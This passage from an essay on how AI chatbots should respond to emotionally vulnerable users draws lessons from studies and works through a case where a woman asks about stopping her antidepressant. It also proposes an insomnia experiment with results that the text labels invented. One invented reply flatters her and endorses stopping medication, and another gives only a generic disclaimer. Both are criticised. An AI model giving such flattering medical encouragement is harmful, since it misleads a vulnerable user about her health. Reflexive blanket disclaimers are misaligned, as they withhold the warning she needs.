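A model should keep warmth separate from agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people less willing to make amends after a conflict. Aquilina and colleagues' simulations suggest that a model can avoid flattery without being cold. Anthropic gives the example of someone who describes a partner's behavior. Claude shouldn't agree that the partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side. It could acknowledge that the argument sounds exhausting and point out that it has heard only one account. Cheng and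 colleagues' experiments did not test this wording.

Four more lessons are inferences from related findings:

- Reveal misunderstanding. Weizenbaum's later script asked users to confirm its guesses, as Woebot did in its 2025 trial. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees wanted a chatbot to tell him what it thought he meant and ask if it was right. None of these studies compared asking with not asking.
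- Describe competence by task. A model might offer to help a man plan what to tell his brother, and add that it can't judge whether his brother is dangerous. Purohit and Heuer's interviewees already drew such lines for themselves. A general disclaimer gives no such guidance.
- State a limit when the user is about to act on the answer. Doubt about particular answers helped people reject wrong ones in quizzes. But some limits have to come earlier. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that she tells all her patients she must act if she fears they will kill themselves, and such a warning is little use after they have confided.
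- Support ties with other people. The trial in which people gave up AI assistants suggests that these ties need protecting, but not that encouragement from a model would strengthen them. Asking what makes it hard to call a friend seems more promising than repeating a phone number, but Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which approach leads people to seek help.

The last two lessons rest mainly on value judgments about honesty. A model should say plainly what it can't do, such as see the person's face in a typed chat or promise that nobody else will read the conversation. What it can truthfully say depends on the product. Some assistants remember earlier conversations, Limbic's system alerts a clinician, and companies covered by Adam's Law may have to alert a child's parents. The developer therefore has to give the model accurate information about the service it runs in. Users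 may confide less once they know who could find out, but they have a right to make that choice themselves.

A model should also avoid claiming that it has human feelings or that it is certain it has none. Saying "I know how heartbreak feels" invents a past, and saying "I'm only a program and feel nothing" treats an open question as settled. If a user asks, the model can briefly say that it has never lost anyone and that nobody knows whether it has experiences of any kind. Otherwise the subject rarely needs to come up. Claiming to have needs is worse than either, because some Replika users felt obliged to look after their companion.

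A model that followed all seven lessons in every reply would be hard to talk to. Each extra caveat distracts from the one that matters, and a distressed person may read several in a row as an attempt to end the conversation.

### Should she stop taking her antidepressant?

Suppose a woman has talked to a general-purpose assistant most evenings for a month. She writes that it understands her better than her doctor does, that she finally feels like herself again, and that she wonders whether she can stop taking her antidepressant. Here are three invented replies. The first claims too much:

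> I'm so happy for you! I know you well by now, and I can tell you're strong enough to do this without pills. Trust what your body is telling you. I'll be with you every step of the way.

This reply uses her feeling of being understood as a reason to believe medical advice. The model has only what she has typed to go on, and it can't tell whether she feels well because of the medication. The reply also promises company that the developer could withdraw next month. She may well follow the medical advice, as most people did with high-stakes advice in the AI Security Institute's trial.

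The next reply only disclaims:

> I'm an AI and can't give medical advice. Your doctor or another qualified professional would be a better person to ask about your medication.

All of this is sensible, but she would get the same reply to a question about vitamins, so it doesn't address the risk she is considering. It also doesn't warn her that stopping suddenly can make her ill, which is what she most needs to know. She may trust the assistant less about everything, or she may feel dismissed and decide alone. If she thinks the assistant is just protecting the company, she may ignore its next warning too.

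A specific reply could be only a little longer:

> I'm glad this month has been better. I can't tell whether it's safe for you to stop, and the medication may be part of why you feel well. I'd advise against stopping suddenly, because that can cause dizziness, anxiety and poor sleep, and the depression can return. Doctors usually lower the dose in steps. What's making you want to stop? If it's side effects, I can help you write down what to tell your doctor, and a pharmacist may be able to answer questions sooner.

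This reply gives her reason to trust the assistant on some points and not others. The assistant is confident about general facts that she can check with a pharmacist, but declines to make the judgment that depends on her medical history. It is warm about her good month without agreeing that she is ready to stop. Its question lets her mention a side effect, the cost of the pills or a plan to get pregnant, each of which would change what she should do next.

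The reply doesn't mention confidentiality or whether the model has feelings, because neither affects her decision. If she said she had already stopped and was thinking about suicide, the model should drop the discussion of side effects and direct her to urgent help. The specific reply follows the lessons, but no trial has shown that it would lead more people to call their doctor.

### An experiment that would test the lessons

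Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to different descriptions of the model's limits and recording which advice they follow. Some of the advice would have to be unsound, so the subject should be one where a mistake does little damage, such as worry that keeps people awake. CBT for insomnia recommends getting out of bed when you can't sleep and advises against going to bed much earlier to catch up. A week of the wrong advice would be annoying but is unlikely to do lasting harm.

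The researchers would recruit adults who lie awake worrying, leaving out anyone who is suicidal or has a condition that lost sleep could worsen. Everyone would talk to the same model about what was on their mind, and receive one sound and one unsound suggestion. Only the model's self-description would differ between four groups:

- The model gives no description of its limits.
- A general notice under every reply warns that AI can make mistakes.
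- The researchers add a specific limit to the unsound suggestion, for example that the model hasn't asked how long the person already spends in bed.
- The model decides for itself where to state such limits.

The last two groups need to be separate because models often express doubt in the wrong places. If the third group did well and the fourth did not, the wording would work but the model couldn't yet be relied on to use it.

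Over the following week, participants would keep a sleep diary, and a wearable device would record when they went to bed, so that the researchers didn't have to rely on memory. These invented results show why they would need to report both kinds of advice:

| Self-description | Followed sound advice | Followed unsound advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| General notice | 55% | 55% |
| Specific limit | 75% | 45% |

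Only the specific limit would have improved calibration. The general notice would have made people warier without making them better judges of the advice, though it would look like a success to anyone who counted only the unsound advice.

By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 330 people per group to detect a fall from 75% to 65% in the share who followed the unsound suggestion. The total would be about 1,300, fewer than took part in the AI Security Institute's trial. Before the model gives any advice, the researchers should also ask people how close they feel to it, to see whether a strong bond weakens their judgment. Afterwards they could ask whether people felt supported, wanted to use the model again and had talked to anyone else about their worries.

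Participants would have to agree beforehand that some of the advice might be wrong, and the researchers would correct it at the end. That warning would act as a general disclaimer in every group, so the trial might underestimate the effect of a notice in ordinary use. Giving people unsound advice about medication would be unethical, so for those decisions researchers could instead show them written conversations like the three above and ask what they would do next.
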